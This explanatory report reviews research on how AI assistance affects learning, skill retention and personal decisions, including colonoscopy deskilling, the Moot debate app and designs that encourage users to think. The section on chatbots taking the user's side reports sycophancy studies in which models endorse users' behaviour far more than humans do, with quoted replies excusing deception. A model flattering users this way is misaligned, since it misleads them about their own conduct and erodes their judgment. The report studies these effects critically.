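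Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had AI. This fits the idea that copying does the harm, but people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without AI. Leaving the AI unused wouldn't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have been less so. The three groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems and couldn't measure motivation well.

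Liu and colleagues suggest that people might skip more problems after losing the AI because instant answers change their sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. People may also simply be annoyed at losing the AI. In the second and third experiments, the group without AI lost a sidebar too, but it contained worked examples or general tips, which are less irritating to lose than a tool that solves the problems.

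If annoyance explains the effect, it should fade within minutes, while a changed sense of effort might last longer and grow with daily use. The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations, because participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing the AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Live Science's verb "erode" suggests a slow and lasting process, which the experiments didn't measure.

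### When students learned more with AI

A 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), shows how much the design of AI help can matter. The trial involved about a thousand high school students. Students using ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, but then did 17% worse than other students on an exam without it. Students using a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, but showed no detectable loss or gain on the exam.

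*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a course on mathematical proof. Students with earlier access to an AI support system did better on homework, but scored about the same as the others on an exam without AI (70.0 compared with 71.5). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people improved at logic puzzles whether or not they'd had AI help. They seemed to improve less when help was cheap, though the evidence for this is weak. A press report could easily describe this result as a loss of skill, even though people improved.

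Some students learn more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI and half banned it, with supervisors watching. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

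On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some of them broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, nobody broke the rules and the difference was 3.9 points. That difference is borderline significant (p = 0.068), but graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to also preferred the second essays of students who'd had AI.

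Time probably explains part of the contrast with ALEKS. The ALEKS students could finish a problem in seconds and do something else, while the Middlebury students had a fixed period and studied for about as long with AI as without it. With AI, they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also knew that a test was coming, and right answers earned them tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

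These students, too, mostly used ChatGPT to explain things. From the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of AI users as working with the AI and 9% as having it do the work, with most of the rest doing both. Students who had AI write for them handed in better first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This supports the same conclusion as the hint-seekers' results in the fraction experiment and has the same weakness, because students chose their own approach. The group that had AI do the work is also tiny, at six or seven people if about half of the 211 students could use AI and 70% of those did.

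The strongest evidence that AI can help over a whole term comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, by Li, Bray and colleagues, including Bastani (2026). The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors that ask questions, practice exams and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or wait at least a term.

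The researchers compared each class's exam results with those of the same instructor's earlier classes, using only supervised exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in classes with the tools, or by 0.32 when every student counted equally. If exam scores in a class have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gain of four or five points. Attendance, participation and course ratings didn't measurably change.

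Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools, whereas researchers in earlier trials chose one chatbot for everyone. They may be right, but the trial had no comparison group using a standard chatbot. Most of the instructors also made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which could have mattered more than who designed the tool. The trial was too small to separate the effects of different designs.

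Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ChatGPT at home, so the trial compares a well-designed tool with whatever students were already doing. If some of them were copying answers, part of the gain might come from replacing copying with practice.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate courses, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned lessons and wrote practice problems for the student, so they worked very differently from a chatbot that gives answers on request.

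### Essays and brain activity

For many people, the idea that AI weakens the brain dates from June 2025, when Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an essay-writing study at the MIT Media Lab. Fifty-four people wrote three short essays, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrode caps measured electrical activity in their brains. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

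The less surprising finding is that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The claim about disuse rests on a fourth session, in which 18 participants switched conditions. People who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers called the accumulating harm "cognitive debt".

But those who had always worked unaided had already practised doing so three times, unlike the switchers. Everyone in the fourth session was also returning to a topic they had already written about. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can reflect inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think.

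In January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues published a detailed comment on the MIT study. They calculated that a design like this needs about 159 participants, three times as many as the study had. They found that the paper didn't adequately explain how it handled up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data. They also noticed that it contradicts itself about which of the two groups in the fourth session was better at quoting its essays. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that handing over more of the work builds up more cognitive debt.

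The Middlebury experiment partially tests the same worry, with almost four times as many people as the MIT study. Its students also wrote an essay with ChatGPT and later wrote one without it, and their second essays were better than those of students who had never had AI. The experiment didn't measure brain activity, and students could choose how much to use ChatGPT, while the MIT participants had to use it as their only source. Still, if cognitive debt doesn't show up in people's later work, there is little reason to worry about it.

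### Doctors who had the skill already

Most of these studies involve people who were learning or practising something. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a better test of deskilling because they already have the skill, and hospitals record how well they use it. A common measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

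In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for some patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and each period lasted only three months, so a change in the patients or the season could also have contributed.

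A larger Norwegian study followed in June 2026 and found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
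|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before. An earlier, smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared the later independent work of six doctors and reported better results from those who had trained with AI.

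The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite research showing that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use AI, a habit that could plausibly carry over to examinations without AI and then fade. On this reading, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less widely, which is closer to a loss of effort than to a loss of ability.

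The Norwegian study can't rule out lasting harm. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over roughly a year and a half could have hidden a loss. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. Every doctor went through the same sequence, so there was no comparison group that carried on without AI.

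A convincing test of lasting loss would measure people's skill first and randomly assign some of them to months of AI use. It would then take the AI away and test everyone immediately and again after some weeks of ordinary work. If the AI group had caught up by the second test, they had only been out of practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews many of the studies described here, similarly argues that brief experiments don't establish durable loss of skill and can't replace a delayed test. *AI as Teammate* considers deskilling straightforward to remedy in principle, because people who have lost a skill through disuse can start practising it again. But students who used AI to get through their lessons have no earlier skill to recover, so missed learning may be the more serious problem for them.

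## The Moot app and personal decisions put to chatbots

People ask chatbots about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. Unlike fraction problems, exam questions and reasoning puzzles, these decisions have no right answer to check against. The Moot app, launched in 2026, has five AI characters debate such a decision and then vote on it.

Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which about one in ten American adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, it was one in five. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about their lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of them, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%, according to the University of Michigan's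 *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*

### A job, a friend and a breakup

The Business Insider story from June 2026 described two people who take such questions to chatbots. As The Next Web recounts it, Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer in New York, consulted Claude about quitting her job, telling her parents and dealing with a friend whose behaviour had hurt her. She described the chatbot as part therapist, part life coach. Dominic Frisby, a financial writer, asked a chatbot for relationship advice and found the reply more useful than anything a human friend had offered.

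An earlier report, Tuoi Tre News' *The rise of the AI gut check* (2025), describes Katie Moran, a 33-year-old from New Jersey who ended a six-month relationship after discussing it with ChatGPT for a week. She had also confided in friends and family. She said the chatbot "made me reflect and have a conversation with myself that I was avoiding".

None of these people clearly surrendered. A week of discussion, as Moran describes it, is the opposite of minimal scrutiny, and asking how to break news to one's parents could easily be offloading. But news stories tend to feature people who are happy with their decision and willing to discuss it. If Nave is right that people don't notice when they surrender, interviews are also a poor way to find them.

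The Wharton measure can't settle the matter either. Shaw and Nave knew which advice was wrong, so they could count how often people followed it. If Yoo left her job on Claude's recommendation, nobody could score the decision, because nobody would know how things would have gone if she had stayed. An experimenter could still count how often people do what a chatbot recommends, but a high rate might mean that they surrendered, that the advice was good, or that they had already decided to do what the chatbot recommended.

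Personal questions also differ from puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, which contain everything needed to solve them. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend gives only their own account of it, so a chatbot can reason well about what it has been told and still give bad advice.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, makes the user's one-sided account a bigger problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared chatbots' verdicts with other people's, since there were no correct answers to check them against.

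Cheng and colleagues gave eleven language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts of three kinds. The first kind was ordinary requests for advice, on which human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. They write that the models' rate was 48% higher. They probably mean 48 percentage points, because their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at 87%, while a relative increase of 48% would put them at 58%.

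The second kind came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts where the consensus among users was that the writer had been in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top commenter on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and wrote that it was unfortunate the park hadn't provided bins.

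The third kind consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the act, 47% endorsed it. A typical model gave only 1,432 such replies, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of the 6,560 statements. The advice figures also exclude unclear replies; a typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, so the excluded replies may not have been harmless.

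They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. The experimenters had set the AI either to take the person's side about as often as leading commercial models do, or not to. Afterwards everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people with a sycophantic AI and people with a critical one.

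| | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The live chat is closest to what Yoo and Moran did, and it had the smallest effects, presumably because people hold firmer views about a quarrel they were in. Still, one point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one short conversation. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

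Neither the tone of the reply nor its label reliably changed these judgments, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for advice on similar questions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared only supportive and critical advice. Without a group that received neutral advice or none, they can't show how much of the gap came from sycophancy making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The Wharton experiments had an unaided baseline to separate such effects. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as support. A group that got no reply would have avoided that problem.

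The Next Web made two mistakes about this study. It named the psychologist Anat Perry as a co-author, but she is not among the six authors, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says she "was not involved in the new study". She wrote a separate two-page commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), for the same issue of Science. The Next Web also wrote that a person's capacity for independent judgment "degrades over time" when an AI keeps agreeing with them. Each participant had a single interaction with an AI, so the experiments provide no evidence about change over time.

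### Is flattery a cause of surrender?

Shaw thinks so, at least in part. He told Dolan that people often slip into cognitive surrender without realising it, particularly because chatbots are engaging and sycophantic. Cornelia Walther of Wharton similarly told Business Insider that when a chatbot agrees with a user's every instinct, the user loses the feedback that would normally make them reconsider.

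But a person who surrenders adopts the chatbot's answer, whereas a sycophantic chatbot repeats the person's own. The chatbot in the Wharton experiments wasn't sycophantic in this sense, because its hidden instructions fixed its answer to each puzzle regardless of what the participant believed. Someone who thinks they were right to shout at their brother, and hears the chatbot agree, keeps their own judgment and loses only the chance to find out that it was wrong.

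Users may also think they have received an independent opinion. According to Stanford Report (2026), the models in Cheng's study rarely told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. In the experiment with labelled replies, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

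Sycophancy could therefore produce the same overconfidence as the Wharton chatbot. People who copy "24 days" are confident in the chatbot's mistake, whereas a chatbot that excuses people makes them more confident in their own. Advice that protects against one problem might do little about the other. For example, forming an opinion before asking helps someone notice when a chatbot contradicts it, but also gives a sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

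### Following an AI on moral questions

People generally say they don't want moral guidance from AI. Nave also studied trust in AI's ethical advice, with Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the three said that most people are comfortable with AI making decisions based on data but doubt its ability to make moral decisions that depend on context. Penn Today adds that this aversion can be changed.

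Whether advice comes from an AI or a human also seems to have little effect on what people do once they have read it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that AI and human advisers persuaded people about equally on everyday moral dilemmas. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found much the same on nine sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save others.

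*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. In the 2026 study, 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted norms. The answers came from a majority of other people, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also explained its answers. The AI that gave explanations influenced people about as much as the human majority did.

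Researchers can run all of these experiments without an answer key by comparing what people choose after different advice. The experiments also compare chatbots with human advisers, which the Wharton experiments did not. On moral questions, people seem to defer to a chatbot about as much as they defer to each other. The behaviour is still important, but this similarity does not support the idea of a third system of thought.

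Landes and colleagues also tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons. The AI defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. People apparently checked that the advice wasn't ridiculous and looked little further. Landes and colleagues describe this as deferring, "but not blindly", which would fit a loose reading of "minimal scrutiny".

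The conformity experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since its authors single out the AI that explained its answers. The kind of advice may explain the difference. An answer that violates an accepted norm probably needs justification before people take it seriously, whereas a sensible recommendation about an everyday dilemma doesn't.

Deference also matters here when the advice is good. A patient can take the correct dose of a drug without knowing why it is correct, but someone who stops visiting a difficult parent because a chatbot recommended it may have to explain the decision to a brother or sister, and "the chatbot thought it was best" doesn't explain much. None of these experiments can settle whether deferring makes a moral choice worse, because that is a philosophical question.

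### Five characters and a council

Studio 42's app *Moot* offers a way around the weaknesses of a single adviser. In its June 2026 App Store listing, the company describes five "expert AI personas": the General, the Sage, the Skeptic, the Diplomat and the Architect. The five, known as the Council, examine a user's question from different viewpoints, challenge each other and cast final votes. The Next Web reports that this produces a recommendation. Studio 42 suggests using the app for decisions about careers, relationships and starting a business, and for moral dilemmas.

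The app is free to download, but users need a Moot Pro subscription to start a debate. They can pay monthly or yearly, and the listing gives no price because it varies by region. In June, the current version was 1.4.4, which only fixed bugs. It is unclear whether Moot was still operating in December 2026.

Studio 42 promises "clearer, faster, and more confident decisions" and compares using the app to asking five mentors for help. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently evaluated the company's claims about the app's effectiveness. Greater confidence is probably the easiest of these benefits to deliver, since even the unreliable chatbot in the first Wharton experiment made people more confident.

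The listing doesn't state which AI model runs the personas or whether they share one. Similar products do it both ways. Manan Jain's *Echo* runs eight "experts", including a psychologist and a devil's advocate, on a single Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for less than a tenth of a cent per debate. Jain reports that the most common question is "Should I break up with my partner?" *Pilot5.ai* uses five separate models and adds a "Minority Report" when they disagree. Using one model for every persona is cheaper and simpler, so Moot may well work that way too.

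### What five votes are worth

To see why this matters, take a question that will eventually have an answer, such as whether a new café will still be open in two years. Suppose that each of five advisers is right about such questions 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent, so that one being wrong makes the others no more likely to be wrong. A majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

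10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they always agree, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. If they always agree on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half, the vote is right about 77% of the time.

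The size of the majority also matters. The table assumes that the advisers are independent and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

| Vote | How often it happens | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

Even with independent advisers, a 3–2 vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, because two votes on each side cancel out. A unanimous vote from independent advisers would justify near certainty. But if the five advisers are really one model that always gives the same answer, a unanimous vote justifies only 70% confidence. The user sees the same five votes in both cases.

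Moot's personas presumably disagree at times, since Studio 42 advertises their disagreements, but that doesn't make their votes independent. A vote is informative only if different facts would have changed it. If the Skeptic votes against nearly every plan, its vote against the café is very weak evidence that the café is a bad idea.

All five personas also work from the same account of the problem. If the user leaves out that the café's landlord is about to double the rent, using five separate models instead of one won't reveal it. Separate models may also share a bias. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic of the eleven models in Cheng's study endorsed people's actions far more often than humans did.

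A majority vote is less accurate than a single adviser when advisers are wrong more often than right. On the Reddit conflicts, the models agreed with the human verdict about 49% of the time. The majority of five independent advisers with that record would be right 48% of the time, and if each adviser were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time. A persona told to find fault might do better than a plain chatbot, but nobody appears to have tested Moot on these conflicts.

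### The case for hearing the argument

The votes may be the least useful part of a debate. An ethicist writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a system called ADEPT in which several AI personas role-play a committee meeting about a hard medical decision. Each represents a moral outlook or a group's interests, such as Kantian duty, disability rights or the practical concerns of bedside nurses. The system stores every prompt, reply and vote so that anyone can replay the discussion. The aim is to set out the considerations clearly, so the personas don't need to be independent. A good objection is no weaker if the same model wrote the argument it answers.

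Personal decisions could benefit in the same way. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A character assigned to raise that point of view, as the Diplomat might be, could supply it. Moran credited ChatGPT with making her think about something she had been avoiding, and an app that argues both sides of a breakup could plausibly do the same for others.

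This benefit depends on users reading and weighing the arguments. Discouragingly, Landes and colleagues found that people were no more persuaded by good reasons than by none. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI's arguments did sway students, but towards wrong answers as well as right ones. Each AI argued for one answer, so these experiments don't show how people respond when several characters argue against each other.

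Moot also ends the debate with a vote, so users can adopt an answer without following the discussion. Someone who came to the app for a faster decision has good reason to skip to the vote.

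## Designs meant to keep users thinking

Shaw and Nave call the vulnerability they found "a design and education challenge" and say they don't want to sound alarm bells. They suggest that chatbots show confidence scores, signs of uncertainty or explanations with their answers. Users could also switch between modes that do more or less of the work for them, and interfaces could add warnings in particular fields. They also want people to learn when and how to trust AI.

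Their experiments tested none of these ideas. The only remedy they tried was payment combined with feedback, which made people reject more wrong answers but didn't reduce the harm, measured against performance without a chatbot. In Wharton Executive Education's article, Nave says a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". That standard is demanding because people with a faulty chatbot would have to do as well as they would have alone.

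### Answering before the AI does

Researchers call a design that interrupts quick acceptance a *cognitive forcing function*. In one common version, people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, then decide whether to change their own. Other versions delay the advice or make people ask for it. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), these designs made people more critical of AI suggestions. But having to ask can't be enough, since the Wharton participants also had to open the chatbot themselves.

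The evidence for forcing designs is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, forcing designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Such people also surrendered more in the pooled Wharton data, so forcing designs may work worst for the people who most need them. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles people give to language models in decisions, mentions research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

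Answering first could also mainly help people who would have been right alone. Someone who correctly writes that the lily pads need 47 days and then reads 24 has a reason to stop and check, but someone who also wrote 24 has apparently received confirmation. More than half of the people who consulted the faulty Wharton chatbot would probably have been wrong alone. Even people who start with the right answer might give in. Jones and colleagues always asked students for an answer first, and many still dropped correct answers under the AI's influence.

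### Writing down a reason

Tao and colleagues tested deliberate friction in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misinterpreted the results the student might get.

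In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and the researchers randomly assigned 64 of them to also write a brief reason for every decision. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. General suspicion of AI would have lowered both figures, so the students who gave reasons had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

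The reasons students wrote were less impressive. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and one defended the invented theory with "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Ten of the 64 accepted all eight suggestions despite having to write reasons, typically in about two minutes, or 15 seconds per decision including the writing. Writing a reason evidently helps some people to think, but it can also become a formality.

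That risk probably grows with repetition. The students did this once, in class, but Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require students to write 50 to 75 words in a log about every decision they make on an AI's output. A student who doesn't want to write the entries can have a chatbot do it. The experiment also counted how many suggestions students accepted and didn't show that their finished proposals were better, though keeping fictitious references out of a proposal is surely an improvement.

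### Confidence scores and careful wording

One of Shaw and Nave's suggestions, perhaps the simplest, is to show users how confident the AI is. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises a 2020 study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. From a score of 70%, a user can infer that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but not which ones. Language models are also often overconfident, especially about specialised knowledge, so the score may be too high.

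Showing users evidence and sources has a similar problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), a paper on how people question chatbots in real conversations, cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it measurably less. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a design by how much people say they trust the AI.

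*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the advice. Ninety-eight people judged whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, they answered and said how sure they were, then could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. They could then change their answer, and immediately learned whether it was right.

The advice came in eight styles. The plain style stated the key fact in one sentence. Another set out the logic step by step, and a third consisted of questions about missing evidence. One style included deliberate absurdities to make people suspicious, and another was misleading. The plain and step-by-step styles were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, and the step-by-step style also encouraged more reflection. People most liked the style that offered loosely related context, but their performance with it didn't match that preference.

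Accuracy rose modestly even with the misleading and absurd advice. Sabouri and colleagues think that noticing bad advice made people examine the claim more closely. People may also have learned from the feedback which advice to distrust, because each style had its own animal picture. Users of a chatbot that is usually right have no such cue to tell them which answers are wrong.

The experiment can't show that step-by-step wording protects people from an AI's errors, because the researchers based that advice on correct information. They also tested each style on a separate set of only five claims, so a few easy claims could make a style look good. They call the study an exploratory probe, which seems right.

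### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Many current AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots show users this text or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people catch mistakes. They gave 125 people who had finished high school eight hard science and mathematics problems each from an Indian entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. Most couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they depended on whatever accompanied the answer.

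| What people saw with the answer (25 people each) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

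People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and this didn't make them reject more right ones. This suggests that hearing the case against an answer can be useful even when an AI wrote both sides, which is relevant to the Moot app, whose characters argue with each other. But each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 14 percentage points either way. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

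According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. But in the paper's table, people shown the model's full reasoning accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, well within the margin of error. So the experiment doesn't establish that showing the reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers.

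In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that showing an AI's reasoning steps can lead users to defer to it. The paper is theoretical and includes no user test. Text such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers come to treat the system as a thinker. People don't defer to every thinker, but AI also has a reputation for outperforming experts, and someone who believes they are watching a superior mind has little reason to check its conclusion. Yet the displayed steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

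Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers, which is nearly the opposite of Shaw and Nave's advice to add explanations. A finding from Palod and colleagues is consistent with Lack and colleagues' concern. People accepted 87% of the AI's answers when they found its full reasoning helpful, but 36% when they found it unhelpful, and they judged more accurately in the second case. The AI was right only half the time overall. This is a correlation, and people may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer.

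A blanket rule against explanations would probably go too far. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can easily check a one-line explanation of the lily pad answer, but someone who can't do the physics can't easily check four pages of exam physics.

### What chatbots already offer

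The most common safeguard is a small-print warning. Every student in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw the notice "AI generated content can include mistakes", but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. The notice clearly wasn't enough, though without a group that didn't see it, we can't tell whether it helped a little.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning. In the exam experiment, showing people a summary made little difference to how many wrong answers they accepted. However, another model wrote those summaries, so the experiment didn't test any company's own product.

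In 2025, the three companies also introduced study modes for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that use questions and hints to lead a student towards an answer. The closest evidence comes from other tools. In Hamsa Bastani's trial, giving hints instead of solutions prevented the exam losses but produced no gain. *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a tutoring chatbot that asked students to connect ideas and explain their reasoning led to better test results than traditional teaching. These results make study modes promising, but they don't show what happens when a student can switch to the ordinary chatbot and get the answer at once.

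Ul Alam's paper also presents PAUSE, a free website where people can examine their own habits. They report what they did over the last two weeks in areas such as reasoning and learning, and take a short test of whether they notice the flaw in a research claim. Ul Alam says there is no evidence yet that the site's scores are reliable or valid.

There is even less direct evidence that education helps. Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question whether teaching people how language models fail would make them readier to say "I don't know". The students in the writing experiment were taking a course that regularly discussed generative AI, yet many accepted fictitious references. General familiarity with generative AI evidently offers little protection, though lessons on spotting particular errors might work better.

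### Advice for engineers and managers

Addy Osmani offers software engineers practical suggestions that nobody seems to have tested as a package. Before running an AI agent on a substantial task, Osmani writes down or imagines roughly the result he expects. If the agent produces something different, the engineer has to decide whether the expectation or the agent's result is wrong. This method adapts answering first to programming and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

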